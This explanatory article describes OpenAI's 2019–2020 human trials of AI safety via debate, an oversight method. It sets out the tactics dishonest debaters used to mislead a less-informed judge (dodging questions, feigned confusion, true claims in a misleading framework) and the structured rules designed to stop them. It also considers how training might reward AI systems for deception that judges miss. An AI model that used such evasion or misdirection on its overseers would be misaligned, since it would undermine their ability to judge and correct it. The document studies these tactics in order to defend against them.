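# How the rules changed in OpenAI's human debate experiments, 2019–2020

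## The debate proposal and the OpenAI trials with people

AI safety via debate is a method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems defend rival answers in front of a judge who knows less about the subject than they do, the judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the winner. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tried these debates with people in all the roles. One player defended the better answer truthfully (the honest debater), another defended a clearly worse answer (the dishonest debater), and a judge who knew less about the subject had to tell which debater was honest. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the team repeatedly changed the rules to stop them.

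The method addresses a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers often train a system by having people rate what it does, which only works if the raters can tell good work from bad. In *Writeup*, their February 2020 account of the first half-year of trials, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy, wrong answers that sound fine. They also cite an OpenAI agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human rater. Adding an opponent might change the incentives, because a second physicist who is paid only if the first one loses has good reason to tell the layperson what is wrong with the answer.

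### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither debater gains anything by covering for its opponent. The suggested instruction to the judge is to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate, because the debates in training have already shaped what the system answers.

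The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for a given judge and subject.

The debate proposal's running example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who had to decide now would choose Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The two players go straight to the point they think will decide the matter, without listing the beaches, prices and weather in each place.

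Behind any answer is an argument tree: a claim, the sub-claims that support it, the sub-claims that support those, and so on down to claims the judge can check. The whole tree may be far too big for anyone to read, so a debate follows one path through it. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on the trials, described the idea in an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the second debater knows where flaws would be and still ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that nobody visited. A weak debater's failure to find a flaw is not much evidence that the tree is sound.

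Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range, and these two figures must add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts is false, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half, Bob again names the false part, and they repeat this until one number is left. A range of a million numbers takes twenty splits. The judge has to do some addition and then check whether one number is prime.

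Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the computation takes astronomically long. They proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge who can make only quick checks, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A judge who checks the answers of a single system, with no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. It became clear only in the later trials how much the result depended on the debaters having unlimited computing power.

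The paper also contains one small machine experiment. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The program arguing for the false digit had to name it before the first pixel was revealed. When it could instead adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. The commitment rule therefore made a large difference even in a game that, unlike a debate in words, leaves no room for vague evidence or dodged questions.

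### Why people stood in for models

The language models of 2018 and 2019 could not debate well enough for their debates to be worth judging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed using people as debaters instead of waiting for better models. Researchers could learn which rules favour the truth, and those lessons could later carry over to machines. They likened this to "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of a computer, except that here the person's role would not be secret.

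Replacing the AI debaters with people required two adjustments. The first was to give the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. The debaters are meant to stand for systems more capable than the judge, and it is easier to recruit people who know more than people who think that much better. The second, recommended by Irving and colleagues, was to assign one player to lie. Nobody has to lie in the 2018 game, and its inventors hoped that two well-trained systems would both tell the truth. But human players might be honest simply because they prefer to be, which would prove nothing about the game. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should end up honest.

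OpenAI started with informal games on a web page. Two players who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge could see at most one pixel from each player. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of the result. A judge could spoil the game by asking each player to list details of the picture rapidly for fifteen seconds, because human liars stumble at that speed and an AI system might not.

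Irving and Askell learned more from two debates on theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. For the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, they let the judge ask questions throughout. Every judge who read that transcript picked the honest side. Irving and Askell did not present the two debates as data, but they did draw the lesson that "the structure of the debate matters a great deal". The trials that followed were largely an attempt to find out what that structure should be.

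They also saw a weakness in the approach that applies to everything the OpenAI team later did. Physicists and computer scientists have much more practice explaining what is true than constructing a consistent, misleading story. An honest debater may therefore win because the other player lies poorly.

### The team and its timetable

OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team ran the trials. In 2019 its main researchers were Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, and they hired contractors to take part in debates. By the end of 2020, *Debate update* listed only Barnes and Christiano as the researchers. William Saunders had built the web interface, Joe Collman had helped develop the structured rules, and Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez had played many of the debates. Irving was listed among the people who commented on drafts.

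The main dates are few:

- July to September 2019: debates in free text (short messages, with no rule about which claim a player must answer), and several changes of subject and of judges.
- October to December 2019: the team settles into a cycle of testing rules on itself and revising them.
- February 2020: *Writeup* appears, with the first full set of rules.
- 19 August 2020: Barnes, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, asks for volunteers to play the dishonest debater.
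- 23 December 2020: *Debate update* appears, with further rules and one failure that none of them fixed.

The team worked in a cycle that began with running debates. If the honest side won reliably, they planned to try harder to break the rules, with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a bounty. If it did not, they tried to isolate the fault in a clear example, designed a rule against it, and worked out how people could follow that rule in practice. Barnes and colleagues wanted to end up with either a set of rules that survived the most devious play anyone could devise or a clear demonstration that debate cannot work for some class of questions. They admitted that even if they found such rules, they would still be unsure about debaters with more than human skill.

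### Questions from *Thinking Physics*

The team tried several kinds of task, including questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotations. It settled on problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions, from mechanics to relativity, that require a firm understanding of concepts but little calculation. The judges found those concepts unfamiliar and confusing, which the researchers considered an advantage because a person judging an advanced AI system would be in the same position.

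One problem that recurs throughout the published material is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the ice melts into just enough water to fill the space it had taken up below the surface. That short explanation is enough for someone who already trusts the principle, but someone who doesn't may find all sorts of stories about escaping air and sinking ice plausible.

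Barnes and colleagues wanted six things from a question:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong on their own, while the debaters reliably get it right. Otherwise a debate has nothing to improve.
2. The experimenters understand it fairly well, so that they can follow which claims are true and how the claims support each other.
3. No single knock-down argument settles it. The interesting problems need several strands of reasoning.
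4. It needs little formal mathematics, where the researchers were already fairly confident that debate works.
5. The debaters can answer it because they understand it, and not just because they have seen what happens.
6. Anyone who does understand it can see that one answer is clearly right.

The last two caused trouble. A question about the strange behaviour of slinkies looked good until the team noticed that videos clearly show what a slinky does, while neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. With several other promising questions, someone tried to write the dishonest case and found that the problem left something unspecified, so there was a fairly reasonable argument for the "wrong" answer.

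Few questions meet requirements this strict. *Writeup* mentions a few that the team was particularly happy with, and in August 2020 Barnes still described the set as mostly a few of the harder problems from the book's early sections, plus some probability puzzles. Irving and Askell had asked for enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance. The OpenAI team instead looked for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", which is a sensible way to find faults but a bad way to estimate how common they are. Even an exact count of dishonest wins on these questions would not show how debate performs on ordinary ones.

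### Finding judges

The team originally planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would then compare these judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier one to beat was judges' accuracy before seeing any information. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the correct answer or a wrong one. The second comparison is the important one because it separates the value of having two sides from the value of having an explanation at all.

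The workers had an incentive to finish as fast as they could, and screening for clever ones did not fully solve this. The researchers also suspected that judges and debaters needed to be able to talk to each other. So they switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

If an hour of careful attention is not enough, hurried workers were not the main problem, and a better judge would probably not solve it. Barnes and colleagues blamed the game itself, which let a dishonest debater evade a damaging question and draw the judge's attention elsewhere. For the rest of 2019 they mostly worked on the rules among themselves, without outside judges or debaters.

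The experiments used outside judges again in 2020, this time with screening. In August Barnes mentioned a procedure for selecting good judges on Mechanical Turk. In December Barnes and Christiano reported that workers from Positly, another online recruiting service, had judged poorly, at least partly because they seemed inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. To address this, candidates were given a short test on which they had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

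The team rejected people who were too good at physics because the trial depends on a gap in ability between debaters and judge. A judge who could solve the ice problem alone would pick the honest side whatever the debaters said, and the team would learn nothing about its rules. Together, the two halves of the test select people who can follow an argument but cannot work out the answer themselves.

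The judges had perfect scores on a reasoning test, so the results may not apply to people who score lower. Irving and Askell had supposed that debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and they could not rule out that real training would need thousands or tens of thousands of judges. Barnes and Christiano do not give the share of candidates who passed the test, so it is hard to say how scarce such judges would be.

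### The question-definer

Even the better physics problems could be read in more than one way, which left the debaters themselves unsure which answer was correct or what they could assume. Debates about the intended meaning of a textbook problem waste time, and Barnes and Christiano saw them as mostly an artefact of the experiment. Long written explanations of each question would not have removed every doubt.

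Barnes and Christiano gave an extra person, the question-definer, the final say on what the original problem meant. A debater might ask whether to ignore the weight of the air in the bubble, for example. The question-definer saw only these questions about wording, not the debate, so neither side could win this person over. The question-definer could read other problems from the same book to learn which simplifications were usual, but could not see the answer to the problem under debate. They also wanted someone who knew no more physics than the judge, because an expert could easily have given away the solution while clarifying the question.

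The arrangement covered only the wording of the problem, so the team needed a different rule for vague words in debaters' own arguments.

### Why the target was 90%

Without the statistical plan, the team needed another way to tell whether a set of rules worked. It set a high standard, requiring judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. By August 2020 judges had 5 minutes for the final round, which suited rules that let that round decide the whole debate on one narrow claim. Barnes and colleagues added a softer condition, that experimenters and players should come away feeling that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage.

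Their main reason was that beating a baseline is not enough. If judges are right 50% of the time on their own and 65% of the time after a debate, a study could report that as a success. But the dishonest debater still wins about one debate in three, and a system in training is rewarded for each of those wins. In theory, honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge prefers it more than half the time against *every* dishonest strategy. Experiments can test only the strategies that the players think of, so a result just above half would give little assurance.

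The other reason was speed. By the usual statistical conventions, it takes around 200 independent judgments to tell a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is tossing a coin. It takes far fewer to show that a rule set falls well short of 90%. If honest debaters won nine debates in ten, they would lose three or more out of five less than 1% of the time. A team that wants to revise its rules every few days can use the high bar, but the comparison would take too long.

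### What the published evidence can carry

*Writeup* and *Debate update* contain worked examples, transcripts, argument diagrams and the researchers' own judgments, such as the remark that one of the new rules "seems to help in practice". Neither gives the number of debates under each set of rules or the share that the honest debater won, and neither reports that any version reached 90%. Barnes acknowledged this in the interview with Filan, where she hesitated over the word "experiments" and preferred "fiddling around".

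It is not possible to say how much any single rule helped, because the rules, the judges and some of the questions all changed over the eighteen months, and the players presumably got better at both honesty and deceit. Many of the people who judged whether a rule worked had also helped to invent it, and in at least one of the published examples Barnes played both debaters. The call for adversarial players was an attempt to bring in outsiders. It offered honest debaters $30 an hour, ideally for two months or more, and advertised for dishonest debaters who were very good at deception and believed they should be able to win. *Debate update* gives no separate result for that test.

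*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how later researchers resumed measurement, in trials where half of the New York University debate team argued about a story that the judge could not read. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is close to the harder baseline that the OpenAI team planned in 2019 and then dropped.

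The missing numbers weaken some conclusions more than others. If a dishonest player wins by a trick that others can repeat, the rules permit the trick, and one clear transcript is enough to show it. The published record is therefore fairly good evidence that the failures were real. It is much weaker evidence that a given rule fixed a failure, because the next player might be more inventive. Barnes did not expect strong assurance from trials of this kind. She hoped for principled arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies, which would be more convincing than knowing that some people had tried to beat the rule and failed.

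## Free-text debates and how dishonest players escaped

In the team's earliest format, two debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, or about sixty words. There were almost no other rules. A debater could argue, ask or answer a question, or change the subject, and did not have to respond to the other's last message.

The 2018 proposal also described short alternating statements, but Irving and colleagues assumed that strong players would stick to one line of argument. In their holiday example, if Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii instead of criticizing Bali, she should lose, because she has in effect admitted that Bali beats Alaska. No rule enforced this in the free-text trials, so the judge had to notice that a player had changed the subject and decide whether it mattered.

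### Ways to avoid a question

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest players could usually get away from the weak part of their case. They had several ways of doing it:

- They ignored the question. The honest player could ask again, but that used up another message, and judges had trouble keeping track of which questions and objections were still open.
- They pretended not to understand. The honest player then had to explain the question instead of pressing it.
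- They complained that the question was too badly specified to answer. This is hard to dispute, because a physics question in sixty words of plain English nearly always leaves something out.
- They asked a question of their own. If the honest player answered it, the debate moved to a subject that the dishonest player had chosen. If not, both players now looked evasive.
- They went back to the most persuasive part of their case and put it in slightly different words. Honest players did this too, so the debates often consisted of two speeches that hardly touched each other.

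Barnes described two more ways for dishonest players to escape when Filan interviewed her. A player whose argument has a hidden flaw can respond to criticism by claiming that the real flaw is in the critic's argument, or by acting as if the critic had been talking about something else.

A player can do almost all of this without saying anything false about physics, so the honest player has nothing new to expose and still hasn't exposed the original lie.

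### An exchange about uneven ice

One short exchange from these debates is about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. After securing agreement on an earlier point, the honest player asks the dishonest player whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place.

This is a good question because either answer would hurt the dishonest player's case. The correct answer is yes, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water however that weight is distributed inside it. An iceberg with an air bubble is arguably just an extreme case of uneven density, so saying yes would concede most of the argument. Saying no would mean defending a false claim about a fairly simple case.

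The dishonest player does neither, but asks what "the density varying" means and whether the overall density (total mass divided by total volume) is supposed to stay constant. In the same message, the player asks why the honest player gives the same answer for A and W, apparently the icebergs containing air and water, when their densities differ.

The dishonest player gains a turn by asking what the phrase means. The point about overall density sounds careful and is a real distinction, but it makes no difference here because the level stays the same either way. To show that, the honest player would have to explain the principle the two sides are arguing about.

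The honest player also has a good answer to the question about A and W. A less dense iceberg floats higher, but the same principle covers both. Explaining this takes up much of a message, though, and the judge has already picked up the idea that different densities should give different water levels. The honest player now has to answer two new questions before returning to the original one.

Barnes and colleagues interpret the reply as an attempt to stall and take control of the debate. They quote only these two messages and no verdict, so the exchange doesn't show how often the tactic worked. Judges couldn't simply punish players who asked for clarification, because a careful, honest player might have written the first half of that reply, and the wording of these physics problems was sometimes unclear.

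### Why evasion defeats the theory

The case for debate assumes that the honest player can direct attention to the flawed part of the other side's argument, and that the result will then depend on that part. If so, a dishonest player needs an argument in which every claim holds up under scrutiny, which should be much harder to build for a wrong answer than for a right one. If the honest player can't direct attention in this way, the dishonest player can include a plainly false step and keep the conversation away from it.

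In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent had made several other arguments. They warned that people might find this rule unnatural. Judges of competitive debates do nearly the opposite and penalise debaters who leave any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. A player who keeps repeating a favourite point is relying on the judge to do this.

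The cat-or-dog game that OpenAI played informally in 2018 handled evasion better. In the paper's example, Alice says that a spot in the hidden photograph is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. If a player makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, the opponent can disprove it by revealing that pixel. An opponent who doesn't reveal it is in effect accepting the claim. In free-text physics debates, the honest player had no similar move that would turn the other side's silence into a concession.

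Irving and colleagues also suggested checking whether a debate is making progress by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new message still changes the judge's mind at the end, the method isn't working. Debates in which both players keep restating their best point seem likely to fail this check.

A dishonest player can force a draw by confusing the judge, which is much easier than making a wrong answer look right. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws just as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless.

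### Would closer reading help?

Filan asked Barnes whether the problem was really human comprehension, since a smart enough judge might notice that a criticism was valid and that the debater had dodged it.

Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental than that. A judge might read closely enough to pick up every implication of what each side has written and still not know the subject. If two physicists argue about a problem this judge doesn't understand, and each says there is a flaw in the other's argument, the judge can't work out from close reading which accusation to follow up. Letting the judge choose the next topic doesn't help either, because the judge would be guessing. The debaters do know which mistake is real (or so Barnes assumed at this point), and the rules need a way to use that knowledge.

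This fits the team's experience in 2019, when an hour of careful judging had not made the debates reliable.

When people debate, treating evasiveness as evidence of dishonesty probably works some of the time. But debate is meant as a training method, and training would reward whichever evasions the judges failed to notice. Those evasions would look like honest confusion, much as the reply about uneven ice already does.

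### True statements in a misleading framework

A dishonest player can answer every question and still win by controlling how the judge thinks about the problem. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest players often broke a question down in the wrong way and then made individually true claims about the parts.

The ice cube with a large air bubble can illustrate this. Suppose a dishonest player proposes treating the ice and the air separately, and argues as follows:

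1. When a solid block of floating ice melts, the water level doesn't change.
2. Part of the air bubble is below the waterline, where it takes up space.
3. When the ice melts, the air escapes and stops taking up that space.

All three statements are true, but the conclusion that the water level must fall is false. It rests on the mistaken assumption that the ice around a bubble sits in the water as a solid block would. The bubble makes the cube float higher, so less of the ice is under water than in a solid block of the same weight. The difference is exactly the volume of air below the waterline.

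Here the honest player has no false claim to attack and can only challenge the decision to treat ice and air separately. That means teaching the judge the correct principle in a few short messages, after the judge has already accepted a simpler explanation. Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go better when the honest player built a case than when the dishonest player had made a compelling one and the honest player could only look for flaws in it.

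The 2018 theory dealt less with how the parts of an argument combine. In the prime-counting example, a debater can't split the problem misleadingly, because the judge can check the addition. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but acknowledged that they didn't know whether it gives the right result in general. In the physics debates, the judge often couldn't tell whether the parts had been put together correctly. The team later added a separate question about whether the answers in a round, taken together, support one side.

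### Attack, defence and the last word

If the outcome depends on who builds the case and who attacks it, the format may favour one side regardless of the truth. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised this concern with the team because it is a known problem in policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and colleges.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former school debater, explains how policy debate handles it. Each team first gives long speeches that set out its arguments, then shorter rebuttals that may not introduce new ones. The speaking order flips halfway through, so the team defending the proposition speaks first and last but must answer two opposing speeches in a row. In the high-school version, that team gets five minutes to respond to thirteen minutes of argument.

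The OpenAI team also worried about the order of moves, because the first speaker can set the framework and the last can make an accusation that nobody has a chance to answer. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how much order can matter. In the six-pixel game, when the lying program could change its story during play, the honest program won 67.4% of the time moving first and 81.5% moving second, a gain of about 14 percentage points. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%, a gain of three points. The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to debates in words, but free text also let liars adapt their story and gave one side the last word.

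Irving and colleagues had listed some remedies. The players could move simultaneously, or play two debates with the order reversed, or the second player could get a few extra points, as in Go. Playing twice would give the judge twice as much to read, and extra points require a judge who can give scores instead of just naming a winner. The OpenAI team went for simultaneous moves, and by the end of 2019 it wanted any new format to meet three requirements:

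- both debaters move at the same time;
- both debaters make a constructive argument for their own answer;
- both debaters get to attack the other's argument.

Each player writes a case without seeing the other's, and then each writes objections without seeing the other's. Neither player can therefore set the framework before the other has written anything, and the honest player always gets to present the correct way of looking at the problem. The requirements ensure only that the judge sees both frameworks. The judge may still prefer the wrong one, and the requirements don't force either player to answer a question.

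### Trying to fix the story in advance

To stop dishonest players from being evasive, Barnes and colleagues considered formal styles of argument, several recursive structures, and precommitment, which requires players to commit to claims before they know how the opponent will use them. The digit experiment made precommitment look attractive, but the liar in that experiment only had to name one digit. In the physics trials, the dishonest player was already committed to an answer but could still change everything they offered in support of it.

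Barnes therefore considered having each debater write down every claim they might use, then allowing them only to point to claims on that list during the debate. She told Filan that this turned out to be "really intractable". A debate follows one path through an argument tree, but nobody knows in advance which path, so the list has to cover all of them. If every claim rests on three others and the tree goes ten levels below the first claim, the debate visits only eleven claims, but the list needs 88,573.

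The problem is worse with an opponent, because each player would look for a question that the other's list doesn't cover. An honest player who hadn't foreseen the question would have no reply, and so could lose under this rule with a correct answer, only because their list was incomplete.

There is also a theoretical objection, which Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on debate for AI safety, set out in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* and credited to Barnes. If debaters must write out their full case at the start, debate can only settle problems in the class MA. These are roughly the problems with a complete proof that is short enough to write down and that a checker, who may make random choices, can verify quickly. The original hope was to use debate on arguments far too large to write down. Elasky added that, according to Barnes,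 the first debates used in practice might still take this form.

Elasky also suggested a milder rule for free text. Each side would set out its full case in its first speech, and after that could add only arguments that respond directly to something new. This would stop players from saving an accusation for the last message. But the judge would have to decide what counts as new or as a response, and judges in the 2019 trials already struggled to remember which questions had gone unanswered.

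In the more rigid formats, players who had committed to a sentence could still argue about what it meant. The team nevertheless gave up on free text. Its next format required only a few explicit claims at a time and took just one disputed claim into the next round.

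## Explicit claims, objections and recursion

The rules in the February 2020 write-up replace conversation with a fixed sequence of moves. The two players write short lists of claims, object to particular claims on each other's lists, and then play another round about one objection they still disagree on. Barnes and colleagues call this last step recursion. The players can repeat it until they are arguing about something small enough for the judge to check.

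When OpenAI announced the method in 2018, it described debates as narrowing in this way. The free-text format left the narrowing to the players, but the new rules require it.

### The procedure

A debate starts with a depth limit, which is the greatest number of times the players may recurse. Each round then goes as follows:

1. One player defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
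2. Both players write an argument for their side at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, and the player's position and supporting claims together may not exceed 250 characters.
3. Both players then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may make as many as they can fit into 250 characters. An objection can be to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
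4. If the depth limit is above zero, each player decides whether to concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that player's own argument. A player who challenges an objection is willing to let the whole debate depend on it.
5. If there is a challenged objection and the depth limit is above zero, the players start a new round about one such objection and the claim it attacks. The depth limit goes down by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
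6. If the players have conceded every objection, or the depth limit is zero, the judge decides. The judge reads all the rounds but concentrates on the last one, and says whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

In step 2, a player may also quote the opponent's answers under cross-examination, a device that the team added to deal with ambiguous wording.

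Because 250 characters is only about forty words, the rules include a notation for reusing text. A player can put a phrase in curly brackets and number it, as in {some text}=(3), then write (3) instead of the phrase. Barnes and colleagues give the example "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)", which would be far longer in full. A player can also spell out what a number stands for, and the judge can trust that the wording is exact.

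These limits keep the judge's reading short. Each round contains at most 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, and a depth limit of five allows at most six rounds. The judge therefore reads at most about a thousand words, plus any quoted cross-examination.

Following a single path through the argument tree also made the trials practical, because a debate over a whole tree needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes told Filan that a related method, in which people answer sub-questions without seeing the rest of the problem, is much harder to try out. A tree of thirty questions would take thirty people, because anyone who had answered one would already know some of the context.

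### What an evasive player can no longer do

In free-text debates, the easiest way for a player to avoid a question was to leave it unanswered and hope that the judge forgot about it. The later rules required the player to concede or challenge.

Under the new rules, the honest player can turn the question of whether uneven freezing changes the water level into an objection that the level stays the same however the density of the ice varies. The dishonest player can't reply by asking what "varies" means or by asking about two other icebergs. If they concede, the principle they were trying to avoid becomes part of their own argument. If they challenge the objection, they may have to spend the rest of the debate arguing that the water level depends on how evenly the ice froze.

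A debater gains little by going back to the most persuasive part of their case. Once the players have recursed, they are arguing about one sub-claim, and whoever wins that argument wins the whole debate. Judges can still read the earlier rounds and may remember a good story from the first, but they are instructed to use those rounds for context, not to decide the debate.

The rules also meet the team's three requirements for symmetry: both players write at the same time, build a case and attack the other's case. A dishonest player must now make at least two claims of their own, each of which the honest player can attack, instead of only raising doubts about the honest explanation.

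The minimum of two supporting claims is presumably meant to stop a player from just restating the answer in other words, and the maximum of four to stop a player from hiding a weak claim among many others. The 250-character limit on objections similarly stops a player from objecting to everything in the hope that one objection succeeds.

Objections to the structure of an argument are meant to counter a dishonest player who says only true things. In the earlier example about an ice cube with an air bubble, all three statements were true but the conclusion was wrong. The honest player can now object that the statements don't imply that the water level falls, and recurse on that objection. They still have to explain the mistake to someone who doesn't know the physics, but they have a whole round to do it, and the dishonest player has to defend the inference.

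Looking back in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano list structured debate as the team's solution to evasiveness. That seems right for the tactics above, mostly because the rules leave a player no turn in which to dodge, which is true regardless of how many debates the team ran. But a player who has to answer can still give a false answer that the judge believes, so preventing evasion isn't enough to make debate work.

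### Letting the dishonest player choose

The players may challenge several objections in one round, but they debate only one. Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled how to choose it, and for the time being they let the dishonest player pick, to be conservative. An honest player who can win under that rule should find it easier to win under a fairer one. If the honest player picked, the team couldn't tell how much of any success came from having the choice.

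Letting the dishonest player choose what the next round covers is a harsher test than the theory calls for. In the theory, the honest player knows where the flaw is and leads the judge to it. Under this rule, the dishonest player can object to something true in the honest argument, wait for the honest player to challenge the objection, and then choose that dispute for the next round, so nobody examines the flaw in the dishonest player's original case.

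This helps the dishonest player less than it seems to, because they now have to support a bad objection with at least two new claims. There must be a new flaw in one of those claims or in the step from them to the objection. The honest player also has some control, because the choice is limited to challenged objections. If the honest player concedes every objection to their own case, the only ones left are those the dishonest player chose to challenge.

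Still, the rule burdens the honest player, who must be able to defend every part of their argument to a layperson, including parts that are true but hard to explain. In later versions of the rules, the players shared the choice.

### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues use a small version of the prime-counting problem to show how the rounds fit together. The dishonest player claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest player objects that there are eight. The players recurse twice.

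| Round | Dishonest player's claim | Honest player's objection | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 (eight) |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 (four) |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 | 7 (one) |

The honest player is right each time, and the dishonest player is always wrong by exactly one, because each of the dishonest player's counts includes the same extra prime. The dishonest player's total of nine primes, with five of them up to 10, leaves four between 11 and 20. That is the correct number (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the extra prime must be in the lower half. In the second round, a total of five with two of them above 5 leaves three up to 5. That is also correct (2, 3 and 5), so the extra prime must be between 5 and 10.

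The dishonest player could have put the extra prime in the other half at either stage, and the honest player would have followed it there. By the third round the judge has only the numbers from 6 to 10 to check. Three of them are even, 9 is three times three, and 7 is prime, so there is one prime and the honest player wins the whole debate. (The count depends on "between" excluding 5, which the honest player had already got the opponent to confirm by cross-examination.)

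The players have no standing objections left after the third round, so the judge decides then, even if the players haven't reached the depth limit. Nobody has to return to the original question, because if there aren't two primes between 5 and 10, the dishonest player's count up to 10 is unsupported, and so is the count up to 20.

The example is a good way to learn the rules but provides little evidence about whether they work on physics, where a judge can't check an argument by adding up its parts.

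### What judges should assume

Barnes and colleagues want judges to look for a lie, rather than weigh the overall strength of the two cases, which is what most people would naturally do. Judges should assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. It follows that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they have lied, and that anything both debaters agree on is true.

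This makes the judge's job much easier. A judge who doesn't understand buoyancy has no good way to compare two theories of it, but may well notice that one player's claims contradict each other. The judge can also reason from claims both players agree on without having to check them.

The wording of the assumption varies slightly. In the detailed procedure, the team tells judges that *exactly* one player is trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. That was correct for these trials, where one player had to defend a worse answer. The looser version, "at least one", also covers a debate between two honest systems, which successful training should produce. Under both versions, if the judge catches one player lying, the other must be honest. Only "exactly one" implies that a player is lying even when the judge catches nobody.

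Neither version is guaranteed to be true of AI systems in training. Two systems might both lie, and a judge who believed whatever they agreed on would believe falsehoods. The team argues that this doesn't matter, because it doesn't change which strategy is best.

Some made-up numbers make the defence easier to follow. Suppose that an honest debater wins 50% of the time against another honest debater, and that no dishonest strategy wins more than 40% of the time against an honest one. A debater who uses the best dishonest strategy in a fraction *p* of its debates, and is honest in the rest, will then win this share against an honest opponent:

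0.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.1*p*

A debater who is always honest wins at least half the time against any opponent. Anyone who lies at all wins less than half the time against an always-honest debater, so honesty is the best strategy. The calculation doesn't use the results of debates between two liars, so the judge could decide those by tossing a coin.

The argument holds for players who have already found the best strategy, but systems have to learn that strategy through training. Early in training, both systems will probably make many false claims, and the argument doesn't cover those debates. Suppose one system makes ten false claims and the other makes one. If the judge notices only the one, and assumes the other system is perfectly honest, the system that made ten false claims wins.

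Barnes and colleagues saw that training may have no gradual path to follow if judges reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but don't reliably prefer less dishonesty to more. A system that cuts its lies from ten to five gets no reward, so it may never learn that cutting them to zero would win.

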